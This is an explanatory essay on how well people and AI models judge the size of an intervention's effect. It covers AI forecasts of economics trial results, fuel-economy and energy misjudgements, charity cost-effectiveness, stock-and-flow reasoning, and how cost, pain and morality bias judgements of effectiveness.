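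DellaVigna and Pope also used measures of accuracy, effort and confidence to identify the most promising fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students. Individually, these students were 15% more accurate than the experts on forecasts that were not used to select them. So an organisation might get better forecasts by testing many people on a few trial questions than by looking for a famous professor.

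It is less clear whether to give extra weight to confident people. In that experiment, PhD students, MBA students and online workers who expected to get more forecasts right predicted the scores more accurately. The larger record from the prediction website suggests the opposite. Until someone explains the difference, it seems safer to base the weights on past results alone. A short record can also mislead, because someone who did best on three questions may just have been lucky.

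### Forecasts from AI models

AI models can now also make these forecasts. Vivalt studied forecasts based on researchers' published plans. One question was how much a set of pricing offers would change the chance that a randomly chosen shop visitor would buy something. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers whose results came out in or after May 2026.

Half of Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 SD of the reported result, or 0.8 points on a school test with a standard deviation of 15 points. Its average error was 0.098 SD, nearly twice its median error, because it missed some results by a lot. Using the average effect from the other papers as the forecast gave a median error of 0.082 SD and an average error of 0.122 SD.

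Some of this accuracy is due to most effects being small. Predicting zero every time gave a mean squared error of 0.040, roughly twice Astra's 0.021.

The models' predictions also needed little shrinking. The calibration slopes for Astra and for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were between 0.86 and 0.90, close to the ideal of 1.

Vivalt also asked the models for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time. For the oldest model, the figure was only 65%. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors, so a range's width gave some indication of how hard the result was to predict. Among people on the prediction website, by contrast, greater confidence went with less accurate predictions, although the two studies measured confidence differently.

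A model might do well because it has already seen the answers. Vivalt tried to prevent this by using results that came out after the models' training cut-offs and by giving the models no internet access. None of the models reported remembering a result from the papers. As a further check, Vivalt removed the papers each model predicted best, up to about half of them, and the models still beat the average-effect benchmark on the rest.

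Averaging repeated forecasts from the same model adds little. Astra's forecasts from two identical requests had a correlation of 0.987, and the second set was about as accurate as the first. Averaging works by cancelling errors that differ between forecasters, but a model that makes almost the same forecast each time makes almost the same errors.

Vivalt didn't collect human forecasts for these questions, so the results can't show whether Astra forecasts better than a group of experts. Comparing Astra's errors with those of people who answered other questions wouldn't be fair, because those questions may have been harder or easier.

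A more direct comparison exists for survey experiments, in which people typically read something and then answer questions about their views. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) had language models simulate people's answers and used the simulated answers to predict the experiments' effects. The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament* cites their work as evidence that the models forecast no worse than people do. But it is harder to predict whether somebody will travel to a clinic for a vaccine than what they will say about vaccines after reading a paragraph.

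### Copying a trial without learning the effect

Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, tested AI models on two trials of ways to get people vaccinated against COVID-19, one in rural Ghana and one in Sweden. They described each participant and the intervention that person received, and asked the models how likely the person was to get vaccinated. They then estimated the effects from these simulated participants, rather than asking the models for the average effect.

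The models did badly without data from the trial itself. In Sweden, paying people 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants the researchers had set aside for testing. Four models trained on related experiments and surveys predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

Next, the researchers trained the models on a fifth of each trial, as a pilot. The models now predicted vaccination rates well but learned little about the interventions' effects. By chance, the payment in Sweden had raised vaccination by only 1.6 points in the pilot, and the models trained on the pilot alone reproduced this error, predicting an effect of 1.6 to 2.8 points.

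The pilot in Ghana was even less reliable, because it had only ten or eleven villages for each intervention. It suggested that the larger cash incentive would lower vaccination by 6.9 points, but in the other villages vaccination rose by 11.2. The following table gives the typical error of each kind of forecast in percentage points. (This is the square root of the mean squared error.)

| Forecast | Sweden | Ghana |
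|---|---|---|
| Models trained on the pilot alone | 2.3 to 3.0 | 6.1 to 13.3 |
| The pilot's own estimates | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| No effect for any intervention | 2.3 | 10.2 |

In Sweden, the models did no better than a forecast of no effect, and in Ghana only some did better. But noise in the trial results alone could produce typical errors of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana, so the trials were too small to show whether the models could predict the effects at all. In Ghana, the models predicted smaller effects than the pilot had found, and Batistoni and colleagues note that this accidental shrinking improved the forecasts.

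These results are only limited evidence against AI forecasting in general. Batistoni and colleagues used GPT-4o and smaller open models, which are much weaker than the ones Vivalt tested. They also had the models simulate individual people, while Vivalt asked models to predict the effect directly. Either difference could explain why the models did worse, and the comparison covers only two trials. Batistoni and colleagues also compared the models with simple forecasts like those in the table, not with people.

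But they are right that a model can be accurate on average over many studies and still be wrong about a particular intervention in one place. The charity needs to know about its own villages, and a low average error across 21 economics papers is only indirect evidence about them.

The Agency Fund and several research groups plan to open the Prediction Tournament in December 2026. It will be a better test because it invites forecasts of trials that have not yet produced results, so no model can have had access to the results. The organisers expect to announce the winners in January 2028.

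### How pessimistic to be

In *We need more goat sacrifices*, Mastroianni (2026) jokes that anyone about to launch a major social policy should first sacrifice a goat, as a reminder of how little they know. Mastroianni's reason is that "an alarming number of our best-intentioned interventions *do not work*". Bowen's results and the overestimation on the prediction website support this view.

Still, a high failure rate doesn't prove that people choose badly. Companies that sell online often test a change to their website by showing it to a random half of their visitors. Suppose a company's staff choose 100 out of 1,000 ideas to test, and 20 of them increase sales. If only 50 of the 1,000 ideas would have increased sales, a random 100 would have included about five of them. The staff would then have chosen four times as well as chance, even though 80% of their picks failed.

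The company can't tell whether its staff are this good without testing some of the ideas they rejected. The same is true of social programmes, and researchers have little reason to run trials of things that obviously work.

Vivalt asks what researchers gain from studies whose results a model could have forecast, and recommends using trials where the forecast is uncertain and the answer could change the decision. This makes sense because the model's largest errors came from a few unusual papers, where a decision based on the forecast would have gone most wrong.

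Overall, the pessimists are right about a single person's estimate of the size of an effect. It is likely to be too high, and the person's job title and confidence are poor reasons to trust it. The optimists have a good case when several people judge which intervention will have the larger effect. There is good evidence that the newest AI models can estimate the size of effects in economics, but little evidence so far about whether they do this better than a group of people.

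Anyone predicting whether an action will work should therefore average several people's forecasts and then shrink the result. The charity could ask five people with different backgrounds to write down a number before they discuss it, and add a forecast from a capable AI model. If it has a record of earlier forecasts, it can use that to calculate how much to shrink the average. Otherwise, it should start from the average effect of similar programmes and move only part of the way towards the new forecast. If cash incentives still look worth their cost, the charity has a reasonable case for trying them in a few villages first.

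## Judging how much an action helps

People who know that two actions both help can still choose the one that helps less. Suppose a family drives two cars equally far, one that gets 10 miles per gallon (mpg) and one that gets 25, and can afford to replace only one. It can swap the first for a car that gets 20 mpg or the second for a car that gets 50. Both swaps save fuel, and the first saves more than twice as much, but the second looks better because it adds 25 mpg rather than 10.

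### Miles per gallon

A car's fuel use is the distance divided by its mpg, so

fuel saved = distance × (1/old mpg − 1/new mpg).

Over 100 miles, replacing a 10 mpg car with a 20 mpg car saves 10 − 5 = 5 gallons, while replacing a 25 mpg car with a 50 mpg car saves 4 − 2 = 2 gallons. Both replacements halve fuel use, but the 10 mpg car uses more fuel to begin with.

Richard Larrick told Duke University (2008) that few people appreciate this. He and Jack Soll asked 77 college students to rank five switches from one car to another by how much fuel each would save someone who drives 10,000 miles a year.

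| Change in mpg | Students' average rank | Correct rank | Gallons saved per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 to 50 | 1.18 | 3 | 94 |
| 18 to 28 | 1.95 | 1 | 198 |
| 42 to 48 | 3.29 | 5 | 30 |
| 16 to 20 | 3.73 | 2 | 125 |
| 22 to 24 | 4.86 | 4 | 38 |

Most of the students (60%) ranked the changes by how many mpg each one added. Only 1% put them in the right order.

This mistake makes it easy to dismiss improvements to the least efficient vehicles. *Global Climate Change and Human Behavior* (Attari, 2009) gives the example of a car that gets 14 mpg instead of 12. Over 10,000 miles, this saves about 120 gallons, more than the 107 saved by going from 28 to 40 mpg.

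Larrick and Soll then tried different units. They told 171 adults about a town with 100 vehicles that get 15 mpg and 100 that get 34 mpg. The town could replace the 15-mpg vehicles with 19-mpg hybrids, saving 14,035 gallons a year, or the 34-mpg vehicles with 44-mpg hybrids, saving 6,684. Among people who saw only mpg, 75% chose to replace the 34-mpg vehicles. Among those who also saw how many gallons each vehicle uses per 100 miles, 64% chose to replace the 15-mpg vehicles.

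The new units helped a lot, but more than a third of the people who saw them still chose the worse plan. American fuel labels now show fuel used per distance, but less prominently than mpg, according to Macmillan Learning's *Framing Fuel Efficiency*.

The family wants to reduce their total fuel use, so gallons per 100 miles isn't quite the right unit either. If they drive the 25-mpg car three times as far as the 10-mpg car, replacing the 25-mpg car saves 6 gallons for every 5 saved by replacing the other.

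The psychologist Ola Svenson found that people make a similar mistake about speed. They tend to underestimate the time saved by speeding up from a low speed and overestimate the time saved by speeding up from a high one. Over 10 miles, going from 20 to 30 miles per hour saves 10 minutes, but going from 60 to 80 saves only 2.5. A city that wants to shorten journeys may therefore gain more by clearing a slow junction than by raising the limit on a fast road.

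### Household energy

Unlike Larrick and Soll's students, people choosing how to save energy at home usually don't have all the numbers they need. In *Public perception of energy consumption and savings*, Attari, DeKay and Davidson (2010) asked 505 people about 15 activities. They told participants that a 100-watt light bulb uses 100 units of energy in an hour, then asked them to estimate how many units other appliances use and how many units changes such as drying clothes on a line would save.

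The answers were too low by a factor of 2.8 on average. People slightly overestimated the small amounts and greatly underestimated the large ones, so the options seemed more alike than they are.

In *Lay perceptions of energy consumption and savings*, Attari (2010) asked people for the most effective thing they could do to save energy. More people named some way of cutting back (55%) than a more efficient technology (12%), though experts say efficiency saves more. Turning off the lights was mentioned by 19.6%, efficient cars by only 2.8%, and insulation by 2.1%. But people may have answered with what they could afford, since turning off a light is free and insulating a house isn't.

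Shane Frederick and colleagues objected that the estimates depended on the light bulb used for comparison. *Consumers' perceptions of energy use and energy savings* (Lesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which Frederick's team asked about the same appliances but used a 3-watt LED as the comparison for some people and a 9,000-watt furnace for others. People given the furnace made higher estimates than those given the LED, and people given no comparison made the highest. People also overestimated more when they answered in kilowatt-hours rather than watt-hours.

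The factor of 2.8 therefore depends partly on how Attari and colleagues asked the question, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much people underestimate energy use. They argued in *Reply to Frederick et al* (2011) that people still overestimated small uses and underestimated large ones, whichever comparison they were given. The light bulb comparison also can't explain mistakes in ranking. Attari's participants thought trucks, trains and ships use about the same amount of energy to move goods, when trucks use about ten times as much as either of the others.

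### What flat estimates show

Researchers often summarise such estimates by a slope. They plot each person's estimates against the true values on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. If the slope is 1, an appliance that uses ten times as much energy as another gets an estimate ten times as high. When 410 people estimated the hourly energy use of 36 appliances, the average slope was 0.31. At that slope, an appliance that uses ten times as much energy gets an estimate only about twice as high (10 to the power 0.31 is about 2).

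The slope combines how well people order the appliances with how widely they spread their estimates:

slope = correlation × (spread of estimates / spread of true values).

For these people, the correlation averaged 0.54 and the ratio of the spreads averaged 0.56, which multiply to give a slope of about 0.30. A slope can therefore be low because people don't know which appliances use more, because they bunch their estimates together, or both.

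Bunching isn't always a mistake, for the same reason that forecasters should shrink their forecasts. The calibration slope used for forecasters predicts true values from estimates, rather than the reverse, and here it is roughly 0.54/0.56 = 0.96, close to the ideal of 1. The calculation is rough because it uses averages across people, but it suggests that their estimates were about as far apart as their knowledge justified, and that their main problem was not knowing enough about the appliances.

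People seem to know more about their own homes. Lesic, Glasgo and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing consumer perceptions of appliances’ electricity use to appliances’ actual direct-metered consumption*, compared what 118 homeowners in Austin, Texas, believed about the electricity use of six appliances with meter readings from those appliances. The average rank correlation was 0.82 for people who answered in kilowatt-hours and 0.76 for those who answered in dollars, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups correctly put air conditioning first in electricity use.

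Homeowners were less accurate about the amounts. For the appliances they overestimated, their average guesses ranged from about 60 to 140 kilowatt-hours a month, compared with readings of about 5 to 70. They slightly underestimated the air conditioner's use. Many homeowners were nearly right, but a few very high guesses pulled up the averages. The answer scale ran from 0 to 1,000, so someone whose washing machine uses 5 kilowatt-hours could guess far too high but at most 5 too low.

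These homeowners were also unusual in that nearly all had degrees and all could look up their appliances' consumption online, though most did so no more than once or twice a month. The ranking was fairly easy too, since the average air conditioner used 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year and the average washing machine 50. Still, it was the ranking they needed most, because never using the washing machine again would save less electricity than using the air conditioner 2% less.

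People who go by other cues can get even the ranking wrong. Lesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found that people tend to think an appliance uses more electricity if it is large or they use it often. Both cues make it easy to overlook a small heater that someone switches on a few times a year.

### Climate benefits

Recent studies have found similar errors about carbon emissions. According to Stanford University's *Why common climate messaging often backfires* (2025), Americans tended to overestimate the benefits of recycling and changing light bulbs and to underestimate those of eating less beef and taking one fewer long flight a year. The University of Geneva's *Why We Overestimate the Positive Impact of Our Actions on the Climate* adds double-sided printing to the overrated actions and driving less to the underrated ones.

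Caring about a goal doesn't seem to be enough to judge accurately how much an action helps. The Geneva researchers note that even people who are very concerned about the environment often know little about which actions matter most. In Attari's survey, people who reported doing more for the environment gave less accurate estimates of energy use. Attari suggests that they may focus too much on what they already do. People can't tell from recycling every week how much carbon it saves, so they could do it for years without finding out.

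### How much charities differ

Nearly any reputable charity does some good, so donors have to judge how much good each one does. In April 2025, the Happier Lives Institute, which evaluates charities, asked 1,999 Americans how many times more happiness the most cost-effective charity creates per dollar than an average one. The median answer was 3 (Happier Lives Institute, *The best charities to donate to*, 2025).

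Lucius Caviola and colleagues had earlier asked a similar question about saving lives among the world's poorest people. The Institute reports a median answer of about 1.5 from 368 members of the public and 100 from 45 experts. In a survey about global health programmes, 1,059 Australians also gave a low figure, 1.44.

The experts' figure is an estimate, and they didn't agree on it. A quarter of them put the ratio at 14 or less. But even 14 is well above most of the public's answers, three-quarters of which were 4 or less. The public's figure is therefore quite likely too low, though it is much less clear by how much.

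The Institute estimates that its five best charities are 131 times as cost-effective as typical British ones in one calculation and about 1,000 times in another, so the result depends heavily on the comparison. The Institute recommends charities and asks for donations to support its research, so it has an interest in the differences being large.

"Average" is ambiguous too. Suppose nine charities produce 1 unit of happiness per dollar and a tenth produces 100. The tenth is 100 times as good as a typical charity, but only about 9 times as good as the mean of 10.9. So two people with the same beliefs about these charities could disagree about whether the best one is 9 times or 100 times as good as average.

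The public also underestimated how much it costs to save a life. In one of Caviola and colleagues' surveys, the median participant thought that the best charity could do it for $100 and an average one for $150. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, put the cost at about $2,000 for the best. If that is right, and if experts are right that the best charities are 100 times as cost-effective as average ones, an average charity needs $200,000 to save a life. Like forecasters who overestimate what programmes achieve, participants were too optimistic about charities in general, which made the best ones look less exceptional.

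Correcting people's beliefs about how much more effective one charity was than another changed some of their decisions. Caviola and colleagues asked 423 people to divide an imaginary $100 between a highly effective charity and an average one, either by giving everything to the better charity or by splitting the money $60 to $40. The share who gave everything to the better charity was 37% among people told nothing about the ratio, 38% among those told that the better charity was 1.5 times as effective, and 56% among those told that it was 100 times as effective.

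If the only goal is to save lives, splitting is worse at either ratio. If the average charity does 1 unit of good per dollar, then at a ratio of 1.5 the split produces 60 × 1.5 + 40 = 130 units and giving everything to the better charity produces 150, so splitting loses 13% of the benefit. At a ratio of 100, it loses about 40%. Yet 44% of the people told about the larger ratio still split the money. Some may not have done the calculation, and others may have wanted to be fair to both charities. *The many obstacles to effective giving* (Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow, 2020) reports evidence that donors misunderstand which gifts do the most good and are not always motivated to choose them.

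In *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, Caviola (2014) reports that donors who saw two charities side by side gave according to cost-effectiveness. A donor who sees only one charity may not know whether $2,000 per life is good, but can easily tell that spending 5% on administration is low. But in Imas and colleagues' experiment, seeing two wages together led people to exaggerate the difference between them. Donors comparing two charities are less likely to make that mistake if someone has already measured the effects, so that they only need to compare the results.

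### Effects that add up over time

People can know the size of every effect and still combine them incorrectly. When people estimate the carbon footprint of a high-carbon item together with some low-carbon ones, they typically give a lower figure than for the high-carbon item alone. *Questions and Answers in the Negative Footprint Illusion Paradigm* (2024) describes this as a sign that people report an average instead of a sum. If one item has a footprint of 10 and another has 2, the total is 12, but the average is 6. Gorissen and colleagues argue that the illusion disappears when the question is worded differently, and the matter is still in dispute.

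Adding is harder when something flows out as well as in. The water in a bath is a stock, an amount that builds up or runs down over time. The tap and the drain are flows, which change the stock:

new level = old level + inflow − outflow.

Suppose a bath holds 100 litres, the drain removes 5 litres a minute, and the tap adds 10. After each minute, someone worried about a flood reduces the tap's flow by 1 litre a minute.

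| Minute | Water in (litres) | Water out (litres) | Level at the end (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 105 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 109 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 112 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 114 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 115 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 115 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 114 |

The water keeps rising for several minutes while someone closes the tap, because more is still coming in than going out. Turning the tap down still helps, though someone who watches only the water might not realise it. If nobody had touched the tap, the bath would contain 135 litres after seven minutes, so turning it down has kept out 21 litres. But if the bath can hold only 110 litres, that isn't enough to stop it overflowing by then, even though someone who watches only the tap might think the danger is over after two minutes.

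Carbon dioxide builds up in the air when emissions exceed the amount that oceans and plants remove. John Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney found in 2007 that many well-trained students believed the amount in the air could stay constant while emissions exceeded removal. Attari compares this to believing that a bath that fills faster than it drains will never overflow. A voter who makes this mistake could support holding emissions steady, expecting this to stop the build-up when it would only keep the build-up from speeding up.

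People have the same trouble outside climate change. In 2009, Matthew Cronin, Cleotilde Gonzalez and Sterman showed people a graph of how many shoppers entered and left a store each minute. Most people could tell when the most shoppers entered, but far fewer could work out when the most shoppers were inside, which is when departures begin to exceed arrivals. Many seemed to assume that the number inside follows the same pattern as the number coming in.

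Changing how a problem is presented can reduce mistakes, but just replacing a graph with a table probably won't. Cronin and colleagues tried other ways of displaying the numbers, more familiar settings and stronger incentives, but mistakes remained common. Helen Fischer and Gonzalez later found fewer mistakes when the task drew people's attention to the overall pattern instead of individual points.

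### Facts, arithmetic and wording

People can misjudge the size of an effect for different reasons, so a wrong answer alone doesn't show what they need to learn. The students comparing cars had the facts but did the wrong calculation, so they needed a conversion to gallons. A donor who thinks that charities hardly differ needs better facts. If people's estimates rise because the question mentions a furnace instead of a light bulb, the question needs changing first.

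These remedies can have quite different effects. In the experiment with 36 appliances, the researchers gave some people two extra figures, 5 watt-hours for charging a phone for an hour and about 4,000 for running a clothes dryer. They gave others the rule that large appliances that mainly heat or cool use much more energy than people think. Everyone then also saw pairs of actions and chose the one in each pair that would save more energy. Guessing would give 50% correct.

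| Help given | Slope of estimates | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 60% |
| Two extra figures | 0.44 | 60% |
| The rule about heating and cooling | 0.36 | 62% |

The two figures made people's estimates look much better, mostly by helping them use the scale, but didn't noticeably improve their choices. The rule improved the estimates less, but it taught people something about which appliances use more, and their choices improved slightly. The difference between the two kinds of help could be due to chance. Still, a researcher who measured only the estimates would have recommended the two figures, even though the rule seemed to help choices more.

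Giving people better facts can also have side effects. The Stanford paper, *Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors*, reports the benefit described in its title, but the researchers also warn that teaching people too narrowly about individual actions may reduce support for collective ones. Someone who has just learned that skipping a flight cuts emissions more than recycling may not consider how either compares with supporting a new law.

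The most useful habit is to convert every option into units of the goal before comparing them. Suppose a household with the average consumption of the Austin homes wants to use less electricity. A new dishwasher costs $600 and uses 50% less than the old one, while sealing draughts costs $200 and cuts air conditioning by 10%. Sealing saves more electricity despite the smaller percentage, because the household uses 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year on air conditioning and only 120 on the dishwasher. Sealing therefore saves 350 kilowatt-hours a year and the dishwasher 60, which is 175 and 10 for each $100 spent.

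The household should also check how long each saving lasts, and whether a second $200 of sealing would save as much as the first, since returns often diminish. If a figure is missing, a rough range is often enough. Even if sealing cut air conditioning by only 2%, it would save 70 kilowatt-hours a year, more than the dishwasher would, at a third of the price.

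## When cost, morality or other uses sway the judgement

The household choosing between a dishwasher and sealing draughts could look up how much each would save. People often lack such figures and judge an action's effectiveness by other features, such as its cost, whether it is right, and what else it is good for. These features matter when deciding whether to act, but they don't in themselves make an action more or less effective; a higher price, for example, doesn't make a mouthwash kill more germs.

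Psychologists have tested whether an action's cost, morality or other uses change how effective it seems. The main experiments didn't measure how well the actions worked, so they show that judgements shift but not how accurate those judgements are. As with the sliders that changed forecasts of a cash transfer, a shift can reveal an error even when nobody knows the right answer, but only if the feature carries no information about effectiveness. A strong mouthwash may well sting, for example, so someone who knows this can reasonably treat the sting as weak evidence of strength.

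### Other uses

People seem to think that something is less useful for one goal if it also serves others, which psychologists call the dilution effect. Zhang, Fishbach and Kruglanski reported it in 2007. In one of their experiments, some participants learned of one benefit of eating tomatoes and others learned of more than one. Tomatoes seemed more effective to those who learned of only one. HubSpot, a marketing software company, puts the difference at 12%, though a percentage of a rating is hard to interpret.

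*Counterfinality* (Schumpe, Bélanger and colleagues, 2018) describes another of the 2007 experiments, in which people listed things they could accomplish in a library. Those who also listed two things they couldn't accomplish there rated going to the library as more useful than the others did.

Zhang and colleagues base their explanation on memory research. In their theory, people store a means and its goals as linked ideas, and each link gets weaker as the number of links grows. If a mouthwash's links have a total strength of 1, its link to preventing cavities has a strength of 1 when that is its only use, but perhaps 0.5 when it also whitens teeth. People mistake the strength of the link for the strength of the effect, so hearing that the mouthwash whitens teeth makes them think it is worse at preventing cavities, even though its effect on cavities hasn't changed.

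*Not just for your health alone* (Zimmermann and Chakravarti, 2022) describes a different effect, also called dilution, in which irrelevant information makes judgements less extreme. That effect could explain the tomato result, because a second benefit is irrelevant to whether tomatoes provide the first, but it doesn't explain the library result, where thinking about irrelevant goals raised the ratings.

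However, specialised tools often work better than general ones. A bread knife cuts bread better than a penknife, partly because a penknife has to fit in a pocket. So people who hear that a product has a second use may have some reason to expect it to do its first job less well.

In *Jack of All Trades or Master of One?*, Chernev (2007) studied this with 227 students and five kinds of product. For example, one toothpaste prevented cavities, another whitened teeth and a third did both. Students saw two or three of the products together and rated from 1 to 9 how well each one provided each benefit. The table shows average ratings for the first benefit, such as preventing cavities, from the 113 students whom Chernev didn't ask about prices.

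| Products shown together | Specialist in the first benefit | All-in-one product |
|---|---|---|
| The two specialists | 7.10 | Not shown |
| The all-in-one and the other specialist | Not shown | 7.24 |
| The all-in-one and this specialist | 7.55 | 6.23 |
| All three | 7.59 | 6.21 |

Students rated the all-in-one product about a point lower when they could compare it with a specialist in the same benefit. Without that comparison, they rated it as highly as the specialist in the first row. Ratings of the second benefit followed the same pattern. The all-in-one product had two uses in every set, so weakened links in memory can't fully explain the lower ratings.

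Chernev suggests that people expect competing products to be about equally good overall, so they infer that a product with more uses must be worse at each. That is sensible if the products cost the same, since a company could charge more for one that was better at everything. Chernev asked the other 114 students which product they expected to cost most. When they expected the all-in-one to cost most, its disadvantage on the first benefit in sets of three was only 0.54 points, compared with 1.38 among students who hadn't thought about price. Expecting a higher price apparently made it easier to believe that the product did both jobs well.

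The students may have been right about the specialized products. Chernev treats the benefit as identical for both products, but a label saying that a toothpaste prevents cavities doesn't state how well it does so. A stricter test would give people measurements showing that the two toothpastes prevent cavities equally well.

The judgements in the library experiment are harder to defend as good reasoning. People who listed two extra goals learned nothing new about libraries, so they had no new reason to think better of them, although thinking about what a library is no good for may have changed how they understood "useful". If the effect extends to all-purpose resources, people may underrate how useful money is for any one goal because it serves so many others.

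### Cost and pain

Schumpe and colleagues extended the theory to means that harm another goal. They reasoned that if a second helpful link weakens the first, a harmful link should strengthen it. In the mouthwash example, if the links must sum to 1 and the link to comfort is −0.3, the link to killing germs must be 1.3. The argument depends on counting harm as a negative number. If links weaken simply because there are more of them, a harmful link should weaken the helpful one too.

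Schumpe and colleagues tested the idea with two mouthwash labels, "It burns – but it kills the germs" and "No burn - still kills the germs". In an experiment with 200 people, those who saw the "It burns" label were slightly more confident that the mouthwash worked. The correlation between label and rating was 0.14, or a difference of about 0.3 SD. At that size, a random person from the "It burns" group would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 58% of the time. An earlier experiment with 49 students, which they acknowledge was small, found a difference in the same direction.

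The labels don't rule out a reasonable inference. Many people have used antiseptics that sting, and the word "still" might suggest that a gentle mouthwash would normally be weaker.

Schumpe and colleagues asked 96 people with tattoos how much getting one had hurt and how well it had achieved their main goal, such as showing off. People who reported more pain tended to report more success (r = 0.42). But pain may have been a fair sign of success, because a large tattoo probably hurts more than a small one and is better for showing off. People who have suffered for something may also want to believe that it was worth it.

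Schumpe and colleagues tried to deal with the objection in a study of another 203 people with tattoos. Each person named a goal the tattoo had served and one it had harmed, such as getting a job. Another 48 people then judged whether harming the second goal would help with the first. The effect the researchers were looking for remained after they allowed for these judgements, which suggests that people weren't just treating the harm as a sign of success.

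However, the effect appeared only in people who cared a lot about both goals. Across all participants, those who reported more harm didn't rate their tattoos as noticeably more effective. An earlier experiment with 144 people found a similar pattern for a painful fitness programme, so the limit may be real. *It's risky, therefore I do it* (Kopetz, Woerner and colleagues, 2019) later applied the same idea to risky behaviour, which extends the theory but doesn't repeat the original experiments.

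Medicines are a good test of whether people treat an action's drawbacks as evidence that it works, because strong drugs often have side effects. Kramer, Irmak and colleagues (2012), in *The effect of a no-pain, no-gain lay theory on product efficacy perceptions*, mention a woman with breast cancer who worried that her chemotherapy wasn't working, because her hair hadn't started to fall out. They ran three experiments to find out whether people generally think this way.

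In the first study, 150 students read an advertisement for a cough syrup described as tasting either great or awful. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated the awful syrup about 0.9 points more effective than the great-tasting one. The difference was 1.7 points among those who particularly enjoyed hard thinking and close to zero among those who didn't.

The second experiment gave weaker results. In it, 106 students rated an allergy drug that could cause vomiting and severe stomach cramps. The 31% of students who took allergy medicine rated the drug 5.2 if these side effects were common and 4.4 if they were rare. The other students rated it about the same either way, though the contrast between the two groups could be due to chance.

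In the third experiment, 199 students read about a painkiller that had been on sale since either 1906 or 2006. Common side effects made the old painkiller seem about 0.8 points more effective to students who enjoyed hard thinking, but made no clear difference to ratings of the new one. If these students simply believed that medicine has to hurt, side effects should have raised their ratings of both. Kramer and colleagues suggest that people expect an unpleasant drug to stay on sale only if it works.

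That can be good reasoning. Suppose companies launch 100 cough syrups. Half of them work, half taste awful, and at first taste has nothing to do with whether they work, so there are 25 of each combination. After a few years, shoppers have abandoned the 25 that taste awful and don't work. Every awful-tasting syrup still on sale works, compared with half of the pleasant ones.

Real shoppers are less thorough than those in this example, partly because coughs usually clear up anyway, so bad taste is a weaker sign that a syrup works. Kramer and colleagues' experiments can't show whether the students gave bad taste too much weight. But once a trial has shown that two syrups work equally well, taste is no longer a reason to expect more from either.

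Effort is a worse guide to usefulness when it comes from taking in information rather than from the action. A hard-to-read leaflet, for example, doesn't make a charity do more good. Labroo and Kim's *The “Instrumentality” Heuristic* (2009) reports three experiments in which people pursuing a goal, such as becoming kinder, thought a means was more useful when it gave them a feeling of effort. Labroo and Kim's explanation is that people put most effort into what they think is useful, then reason backwards from effort to usefulness.

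A false belief about cost can make a treatment work better. Schumpe and colleagues cite a study in which patients with Parkinson's disease moved better after a placebo they believed was expensive than after one they believed was cheap. A high price may therefore help when the outcome depends partly on what the patient expects, but it won't help a detergent remove stains.

### Right and wrong

The psychologist Peter Ditto told Murdock, of the University of California's newsroom, that almost everyone who believes torture is wrong also believes it doesn't work. But the two claims are separate, because an interrogator could get accurate information through torture even if torture is wrong.

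In *What Dilemma?*, Liu and Ditto (2013) studied how people's moral judgements of a policy relate to their beliefs about its costs and benefits. Participants considered capital punishment, harsh interrogation, stem cell research and teaching pupils about condoms. For each issue, they rated how wrong the policy was regardless of its results, then answered questions about its costs and benefits. According to Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*, the 1,567 participants were visitors to a psychologist's website, so they weren't a random sample of the public.

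On all four issues, the more immoral people thought a policy was, the less good and more harm they expected it to do. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, call the relation strong but give no figure. They found the same pattern for other issues, including marijuana and same-sex marriage. The lawyer and psychologist Dan Kahan, writing for the Cultural Cognition Project, notes that the pattern held across the political spectrum and was somewhat stronger among conservatives.

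These surveys are correlational, so they don't show that people's moral views changed their factual ones. Someone might reasonably oppose capital punishment because they think it doesn't prevent murder. Liu and Ditto tried to avoid this problem by asking people to ignore the results, but people may find that hard.

Liu and Ditto also ran an experiment, measuring people's beliefs about capital punishment before and after giving them an essay that argued either that the punishment was moral in itself or that it was immoral. Neither essay mentioned costs or benefits. People who read that it was immoral moved towards thinking it less likely to prevent crime and more likely to kill innocent people. Those who read the other essay moved the opposite way. Liu and colleagues report the direction of these changes but not their size.

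This design largely rules out evidence as the reason people's answers differed, because the essays contained none about whether the punishment works. If the two groups began with similar beliefs, at least one of them must have moved away from the truth. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected and answered accordingly, but their answers about deterrence would still have changed for reasons unrelated to whether the punishment works.

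Liu and colleagues think this happens because people dislike believing that a wrong act has good results. Moral reactions are hard to change, so people adjust their beliefs about the facts instead. Liu and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ames and Lee that fits this explanation, in which participants read about a terrorist plot that interrogators foiled using both coerced and freely given information. Participants who accepted harsh interrogation thought the coerced information was more valuable. That study is also correlational, so it supports the pattern but doesn't replicate the essay experiment.

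Evidence doesn't necessarily settle such disagreements. Time describes a 1979 experiment in which Stanford students assessed two studies of whether capital punishment deters crime. The studies used the same methods, but supporters and opponents judged their quality very differently. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since a surprising result is more likely to come from a mistake, but people who reject every unwelcome study can never find out they are wrong.

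Careful thinkers aren't necessarily safe from these influences. Kahan argues that people who reason well may be better at finding arguments for what they already want to believe. In Kramer and colleagues' experiments, the students whose judgements changed with a medicine's taste were those who enjoyed hard thinking. Their reasoning may have been sound, but it made them more sensitive to the taste.

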